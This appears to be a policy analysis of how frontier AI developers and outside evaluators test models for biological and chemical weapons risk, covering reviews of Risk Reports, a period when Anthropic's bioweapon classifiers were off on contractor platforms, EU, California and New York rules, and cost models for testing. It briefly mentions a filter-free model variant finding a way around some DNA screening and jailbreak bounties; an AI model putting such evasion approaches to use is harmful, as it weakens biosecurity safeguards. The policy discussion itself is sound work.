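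An outsider could have checked the chemistry ratings for Mythos 5.1 without running a trial. SecureBio's review of one of Anthropic's Risk Reports describes a simpler arrangement, in which the assessor sees the unpublished data behind a decision, gets answers to follow-up questions and publishes its own conclusions. An assessor could have read the three chemistry experts' exchanges with the model and asked why their ratings differed so widely.

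An outside review can find real faults, as METR (2026) showed when it examined the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on AI automating AI research. Because the automated tests had saturated, that part's conclusion depended on a survey of 16 employees, and METR judged that the report did not adequately support it. For its updated review, METR drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

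In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges the ties, and works in a building that also hosts some AI company staff. These ties evidently didn't prevent METR from publishing an unwelcome verdict. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end the arrangement after a verdict it disliked more.

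A review of this kind would do less for models that Anthropic treats as above CB-1 by default. A reviewer can check whether the evidence supports Anthropic's claim that a model is below CB-2. But when Anthropic treats a model as above CB-1 only as a precaution, it makes no claim about what the model can do, which leaves the reviewer little to dispute. Anthropic has already conceded that the evidence is thin, so only a new test would add anything.

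Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its Risk Reports in some circumstances, by reviewers who see nearly everything and have no major conflicts of interest. In February, Anthropic said its models didn't yet require such a review. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can also demand one but had not done so by August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

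The larger planning exercises for Mythos 5.2 in November partly address the complaint about small numbers. An outside reviewer is still needed, and could press Anthropic to answer Mowshowitz's question about what would have changed its decision.

### Whether developers cut their own tests

If outsiders test a model for free, its developer might stop running its own tests, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have done so. Its system card for GPT-5.5 lists seven biological tests that the company ran itself, including ones on predicting how proteins bind and designing DNA sequences, alongside separate evaluations by SecureBio and CAISI. OpenAI describes outside evaluations as a supplement to those its framework requires. It might still have run more tests of its own without them.

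Anthropic depends more on outsiders at CB-1. SecureBio helped develop all three tests that Anthropic still aims specifically at that threshold, according to *SecureBio*, a reference page about the organisation. Anthropic was already using SecureBio's virology test when it designated Opus 4, and no outsider took over the written planning trial that has since disappeared from Anthropic's evidence. Leaving work to outsiders therefore doesn't explain the decline, although outside testing may have made it less noticeable.

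Outside evaluators risk displacing the most testing where a developer still has a strong motive to test, because it can cut only tests it would otherwise have run. Suppose a developer spends $4 million a year on tests at the next threshold. If an outsider spends $2 million on similar tests and the developer cuts its own spending by $1.5 million, total spending rises by only $0.5 million. At the threshold where it already treats its models as high-risk, the developer spends just $0.2 million, on rerunning old tests. Even if it stopped completely, the outsider's $2 million would raise total spending there by $1.8 million.

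Outsiders have a good reason to pay for trials with novices, which developers have largely stopped running, even though novel weapons (CB-2) might do more harm. Outsiders' results on CB-2 could still be worth more per dollar than those trials if the developer's own CB-2 tests were poor or nobody believed them.

### Capability or safeguards

SecureBio's tests are evidence against another worry, that a developer will ask outsiders to test only the safeguards once it has designated a model high-risk. OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 Sol as High in biology and chemistry, yet SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the model's capabilities as well as its safeguards. A "railfree" variant did better on SecureBio's DNA-screening test than any model it had tested before. The variant found an approach that evades some screening systems but would be inconvenient for an attacker to carry out.

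SecureBio asks on principle for two versions of a model, one as close as possible to what customers will use and one without safety filters or safety training. Comparing them shows how much the safeguards reduce the help a user gets. The tests still don't establish whether a model is above the High threshold, because they don't measure how much novices achieve with it.

Outside evaluators still have strong reasons to spend much of their time on safeguards. A developer that assumes its model is dangerous relies on safeguards to protect people, and it may not notice when they fail. The Next Web reports one such failure from Anthropic's August Risk Report. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133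 million exchanges. Many of the vendors that supplied these workers couldn't have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers that CB-1 describes.

A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find suspicious exchanges without going back to the transcripts. Anthropic had a model search them, and the model flagged 1,197 exchanges as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but it now thought it more likely that there were similar gaps it didn't know about. It had overlooked these platforms in its February Risk Report.

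Neither a test of the models' biological knowledge nor even a generous bounty would have revealed this. OpenAI (2026) has doubled its top reward for a universal jailbreak on biology to $50,000, but such rewards help to find weaknesses in classifiers that are running. To discover where classifiers aren't running, an outsider has to be able to ask who can reach the model and by what route, and check the answer against the company's systems. Evaluators with an employee's access are well placed to do that, so it would make sense to extend their work to the safeguards against weapons.

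They would still need evidence about capability, because the danger in those eleven months depends on how much an unguarded model could have helped one of the 50,000 contractors make a weapon. For models from mid-2025, the best public evidence comes from Active Site's study of novices.

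## What regulators can change

Developers decide which outside evaluators to admit and what they can test, unless a law requires otherwise. The European Union and California already regulate the strongest AI models, and New York will do so from January 2027. The EU's rules come closest to requiring the tests that default high-risk designation discourages. The California and New York laws mostly require developers to publish what they have chosen to do.

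### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how they can do this. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that following the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't on the list of signatories. A developer that hasn't signed has to demonstrate compliance another way.

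Signatories to the Code must examine every covered model for four dangers, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before release they must run evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", including some open-ended testing. Evaluators must draw out as much of the model's ability as a real attacker could, and they need access to a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives question sets, red-teaming and uplift trials as examples of suitable methods but doesn't require an uplift trial.

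According to the Code, at least 20 business days is a suitable period for most evaluations. That is long enough for a written trial but half as long as the laboratory work in Active Site's trial. It is far longer than the week SecureBio had with GPT-5.5.

Independent evaluators have to test the model as well. A signatory can go without them if the new model is "similarly safe" to an older one, or if the signatory has searched properly for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the model, again including a version with few safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. On paper, these requirements go further in biology than the agreements Anthropic and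 OpenAI made with evaluators in autumn 2026, none of which covered biological capability.

### Assuming the worst under the Code

The Code's rules on evaluation don't exempt a developer that assumes its model is dangerous. One opening principle allows less advanced methods only where they can conclusively rule out the risk. Another ties the amount of scrutiny to the level of risk, so a developer that treats a model as high-risk should expect to examine it more closely. The developer must also send the EU's AI Office a report comparing the model's risk when its safeguards are on to its risk when evaluators have drawn out its full abilities. The report must therefore estimate the danger of the unguarded model, although an estimate as rough as "moderate" is acceptable.

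A developer can still do less for models that count as similarly safe to a reference model. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, and the developer must know of nothing else that would make it materially riskier. The reference model's risk only has to be acceptable, and good safeguards can make even a dangerous model's risk acceptable. A smaller model such as Claude Sonnet 5, released with the same protections as a more capable one, could probably qualify and skip external evaluation, although a good test would be most useful for models like that.

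The Code also requires developers to define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and to leave a safety margin for the limits of their tests. A developer can place a model in one tier by default and concentrate on showing that it is below the next. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the EU Code and California's law, takes this approach. OpenAI gives default designation as an example of a safety margin.

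A developer that treats its model as high-risk by default must still keep testing, but the Code gives it little reason to look for a better test of whether the model has reached the threshold it is already assumed to have reached. Much depends on what the AI Office counts as state of the art. If it decided to include laboratory trials with novices, signatories would have to run them or explain why they weren't appropriate. If it accepts automated questions and expert red-teaming, developers can carry on much as before.

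The Code's requirements for safeguards are stricter. The more a developer relies on safeguards to call a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it has to test them, including against jailbreaks. A default designation therefore shifts a signatory's legal duties towards testing safeguards, in line with the second view.

### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far third parties were involved. The law doesn't require any particular test or threshold, so a developer could comply by writing in its framework that it will treat a model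 as dangerous whenever it can't show otherwise, and then doing so.

An earlier version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. But the auditors would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, so a developer with undemanding protocols could have passed easily.

Making developers follow their own frameworks also discourages ambitious promises. A company that commits to a laboratory trial in its framework has to run one, or publish a changed framework and justify the change. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that can go beyond them. It welcomed the California law for making permanent the kind of transparency that responsible developers already practised. The law may stop developers from publishing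 less than they do now, but it won't make them test more. The voluntary policy doesn't specify tests either. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company can't yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

Polinsky and Shavell warn that firms test less when they must publish every result. Their warning applies to the California law, which requires developers to disclose test results but doesn't require any particular tests. The EU Code has less of this problem because it also requires the tests and sends the detailed results to a regulator instead of the public.

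New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation.

Penalties of this size may be too small to make a developer keep an expensive promise. In the earlier example where 60% of the cost of safeguards would continue anyway, a $3 million test was worth $1.5 million to the developer. If the developer had promised the test in its framework, running it would leave the company $1.5 million worse off, while skipping it would bring a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation. A later fine of $3 million would change the calculation only if the chance of paying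 it were above 50%. (Developers also care about their reputations, so the fine isn't the only deterrent.)

New York could require more of developers without passing another law, because the amended RAISE Act gives its Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking powers, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But the federal government might object. An executive order of December 2025, described in the firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". A state rule requiring every developer to run laboratory trials would be an obvious target.

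### Making a test worth buying

Regulators can also make developers want to test, by changing the terms of the earlier formula:

private value of the test = q × r × (1 − k) × S × (1 − d/L)

The developer buys the test if this value exceeds its cost, T. In the example, the model has a 30% chance of being below the threshold (q), the test has a 50% chance of showing it (r), 60% (k) of the $50 million cost of safeguards (S) continues anyway, and the test takes half the model's commercial life (d/L).

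| Change | Term | Value to developer | Cost to developer | Does it buy the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $1.5 million | $3 million | no |
| Others pay half | T | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | breaks even |
| The trial takes half as long | d | $2.25 million | $3 million | no |
| A recognised exit raises r to 0.8 | r | $2.4 million | $3 million | no |
| Half the cost and half the time | T and d | $2.25 million | $1.5 million | yes |
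| Half the time and a recognised exit | d and r | $3.6 million | $3 million | yes |

None of these changes is enough alone, but some are enough in pairs. A government that can't pay for tests could still get the developer to buy one if it let models that pass leave the high-risk category and helped to set up faster trials.

Shared funding is the simplest remedy. In a June framework for legislation, Anthropic (2026) suggested that governments pay independent evaluators or arrange a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company it examines. It also suggested that an agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high, so that developers can't choose a lenient one.

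Speeding up the standard trial matters more when developers replace models quickly. If a trial would take 90% of a model's life, its result is worth only $300,000 to the developer. Halving the time raises that to $1.65 million. If the trial would outlast the model, subsidising half its cost doesn't make it worth running, because the developer gains nothing from clearing a model it has already replaced. A continuous trial that new models can join would help, and a regulator could encourage one by agreeing in advance to accept its results.

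With a recognised exit, the regulator publishes what evidence would clear a model and commits to accepting it. This would increase r because the developer would know that a good result is enough. But even if r rose to 1, the test would be worth only $3 million, the same as it costs.

An exit from the high-risk default also makes a bad test more dangerous. Suppose the test clears half of the models below the threshold and one in five of those above it. If 70% of models are above the threshold, 48% of the cleared models would be dangerous. If the test cleared only one in 50 of the models above the threshold, about 9% would be. Henry and Ottaviani's advice to commit to a somewhat lower standard of proof suits drugs better than biological weapons, where even 9% may be far too many. A regulator should probably set a demanding standard, accept that few models will meet it, and offer partial relief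 for partial evidence.

### Warning levels between the thresholds

To ease requirements partially, regulators need steps smaller than a full threshold. A June 2026 proposal would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them. Each level would depend on something the developer can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how often an expert has to correct the model's work. The developer would commit in advance to what it will do at each level.

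The proposal addresses an imbalance in how developers judge evidence. A developer needs evidence that a model could help with nearly the whole process of making a novel weapon to conclude that it has crossed CB-2, but can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to a single step where the model's help is missing or uncertain. Nobody can ethically test the whole process, so worrying results on parts of it will always look insufficient. Anthropic, for example, judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but still added protections against novel weapons. With warning levels, the same results could have triggered those protections under a rule that outsiders could check.

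Levels of this kind were proposed to bring about earlier escalation, but they could also reward a developer for showing that its model doesn't help with a particular step. Suppose the $20 million of safeguards that the developer could save in the example is split equally between four steps of making a weapon. The model has only a 30% chance of being below the overall threshold, but a 60% chance of giving no meaningful help with any given step. If a trial has the same 50% chance of showing this when it is true, the developer can expect to save 30% of the $20 million, or $6 million. The result arrives halfway through the model's life, which leaves $3 million, twice the original value and just enough to cover the test.

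The steps would have to be separable, though, and help with one step of building a weapon can make up for weakness in another. Attackers could also use a published list of steps and their warning levels to see where models are most useful, and developers would have a reason to argue about each measure. Still, the EU Code already requires measurable tiers, so the AI Office could ask for more of them without changing its approach. In its July policy, Anthropic says that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might make sense for AI that automates research, but it doesn't suggest the same for biology.

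### Designations that expire

A regulator could also limit how long a developer may rely on a default designation. At present, a developer can keep using one model's designation to support the next model's indefinitely, as happened between Claude Opus 4 and Mythos 5.1. An expiry date would require the developer to reassess the designation using new evidence, perhaps once a year for a whole family of models.

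The safeguards should stay in place when the designation expires; otherwise a developer could get rid of them by doing nothing. Only the developer's permission to keep relying on the old assumption should run out. If it didn't renew in time, it might have to pay a fine, admit an outside evaluator or delay its next release. In the example, any consequence that cost the developer more than $1.5 million would make up the gap between the test's value and its cost.

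Renewal would have to require a test that could have changed the answer, since otherwise rerunning a saturated question set would be enough. Renewal should also take little work for models that are plainly dangerous. For a model like Mythos 5, a regulator might need only recent expert red-teaming and a small trial, and another eight weeks in a laboratory would waste the time of scarce specialists.

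The EU Code contains a similar rule. If a reference model loses its status as safe, a developer that relied on it has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it had skipped. The Code also lets developers reuse earlier assessments as long as they are "still appropriate". The AI Office could say that an assumption is no longer appropriate if nobody has tested it for a year.

### A duty to test

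The formula doesn't apply under a legal duty to test, because the developer has to test even when the result is worth nothing to it. Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, argued for such a duty a week after Anthropic designated Opus 4. *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025) argues that a company that delays a release to test more carefully risks losing ground to a less cautious competitor. Adler therefore suggested a minimum testing period for the leading models. A developer would not lose ground by waiting if its competitors had to wait too.

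In the example, a result that arrived before release would be worth $3 million, because the developer could save money over the model's whole life. But the developer would also lose revenue while waiting for the result. Mythos 5.1 had a successor after 69 days, so holding it back for an eight-week trial would have taken up most of that time. A minimum period of about four weeks, like the one in the EU Code, is more realistic, but it would favour trials on paper.

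Anthropic's June proposal would require the largest developers to test for four dangers, including biological weapons, and to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. Penalties for missing tests would rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue, which would correct the weakness of New York's fines. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a 1% fine would be $100 million. A chance of more than 1.5% of paying that fine would outweigh the $1.5 million saved by skipping the test.

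The proposal doesn't say which tests would count. A developer that only wants to comply will choose the cheapest, which is usually a saturated test, one that no longer tells models apart. The agency could act if an evaluator had too little time or access. That would help, but it wouldn't make a saturated test distinguish between models. At little expense, the agency could also require developers to state before each test what result would lead them to change a model's designation. If no result would, the agency would know that the test was only for appearances.

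### The case against required tests

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can give a false sense of security. A low score is evidence of safety only if the evaluators have thought of every way the model could cause harm and drawn out everything it can do, and if a model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous one. The paper says developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, though not easily. It proposes requiring developers to publish and defend the assumptions, let outside experts review them, and halt development where the defence is inadequate.

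They don't oppose testing, and would probably run the tests even when nobody can justify the assumptions, as long as nobody uses the results to argue that a model is safe. The objection is therefore much stronger against letting models leave high-risk status by passing tests than against requiring the tests. If a developer keeps its safeguards whatever the result, a poor test wastes money but doesn't expose anyone to a dangerous model. The waste still matters, though. European chemical companies submitted a lot of poor data when the law required them to submit something, and AI developers might do the same.

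Required tests could also take people away from safeguards. The EU Code expects evaluation teams to include people with, for example, a doctorate or three years' work in a relevant field. Few such people know about biological weapons, and developers need some of them to decide what the classifiers should block. Finding people was also the main obstacle to running Active Site's trial. The shortage would get much worse if every developer had to run its own trial for every release. A shared trial once or twice a year would need far fewer people, which is a reason to apply the testing requirement to families of models rather than to each release.

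Test results can be dangerous. A good uplift trial shows which steps of making a weapon a model helps with, and the logs may contain that help. The EU Code requires developers to send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In biology, some of those samples could be dangerous to store. California lets developers redact published documents for public safety, provided they keep the originals for five years. Each evaluator with access to a model without safeguards is also another possible source of a leak. Anthropic proposes requiring evaluators to protect such access in proportion to its sensitivity. These risks don't rule out a duty to test, but they are a reason to use a few well-protected evaluators rather than many, and to report results to a regulator rather than publish them in full.

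### Requiring evidence on safeguards instead

A regulator could require proof that a model's safeguards work, regardless of the model's ability. Anthropic recommends roughly this for the whole industry. Under its July policy, the developer of a model above CB-1 should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Because this standard concerns the risk that remains with the safeguards on, a developer could meet it without establishing that the unguarded model was dangerous.

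Such a rule suits models that are very probably above the threshold. It directs effort to the part of the system that protects people, and results arrive quickly enough for developers to fix a classifier before release. It would also cover failures such as the missing classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

Its weakness is that the strength a safeguard needs depends on how much the model helps, as Clymer and colleagues' calculation shows. Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it assessed its ASL-3 safeguards against seven criteria in its policy. It had difficulty setting a precise target for robustness, partly because the possibility of AI helping people to make such weapons was "not yet empirically established".

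A regulator could avoid this problem by setting the assumption itself. In the earlier example, it might tell developers to assume that a model adds 0.4 percentage points a week to an attacker's chance of success. Safeguards would then have to make attackers spend seven hours on evasion for every hour of useful work. A developer that thought its model gave less help could run a trial and, if the results supported this, build weaker safeguards. This would be a penalty default in which stronger evidence earns a larger reward. Most developers would probably accept the assumption and build the safeguards, because classifiers have become cheap. Closed models would then have well-tested protection, but the regulator would still have no measurement of how dangerous they are.

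### What governments lose without an answer

The public needs to know how dangerous models are even when every developer has good safeguards. Suppose a government is considering a $100 million biosecurity programme. The programme would prevent $300 million of expected harm if AI gives novices strong help, but only $20 million if it doesn't, and the chance of strong help is 30%. On average the programme prevents $104 million of harm, so the government narrowly decides to pay for it. A perfect test would let it cancel the programme in the 70% of cases where AI doesn't give strong help, saving a net $80 million each time, so the test is worth $56 million on average. Real tests are far from perfect, but one could be worth much less than this and still be worth more than $3 million.

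A default high-risk designation can't replace a test that tells dangerous models from safe ones, because a developer may designate a model whether the chance that it is dangerous is 10% or 90%. A developer's uncertainty is also a weak argument for asking governments and competitors to follow its example, as Anthropic found.

Governments may have to help secure AI models themselves. Anthropic cites RAND's conclusion that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. A government is unlikely to commit those agencies to protecting a private company's models only because the company couldn't rule out a risk.

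Evidence is most needed for open-weight models, which users can run without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing its weights, but other developers may not be as careful. Adler reports that when Anthropic tested a DeepSeek model in early 2025, Anthropic's leaders found almost no barriers to it answering sensitive questions about biological weapons, although the model wasn't yet very capable in that field.

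Open-weight models also affect how much protection closed models need. The EU Code exempts a model from its security requirements if its capabilities are inferior to those of a model that anyone can download. That is reasonable, because a thief would gain little. But each more capable open release can then lower the protection required for closed models, even if no one has measured what the open model can do.

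Adler points out that American law has limited reach over foreign developers, so controlling the most dangerous open releases would take international agreement. A government would need stronger evidence to persuade another government to stop the release of a valuable product than a developer needs to turn on its own classifiers.
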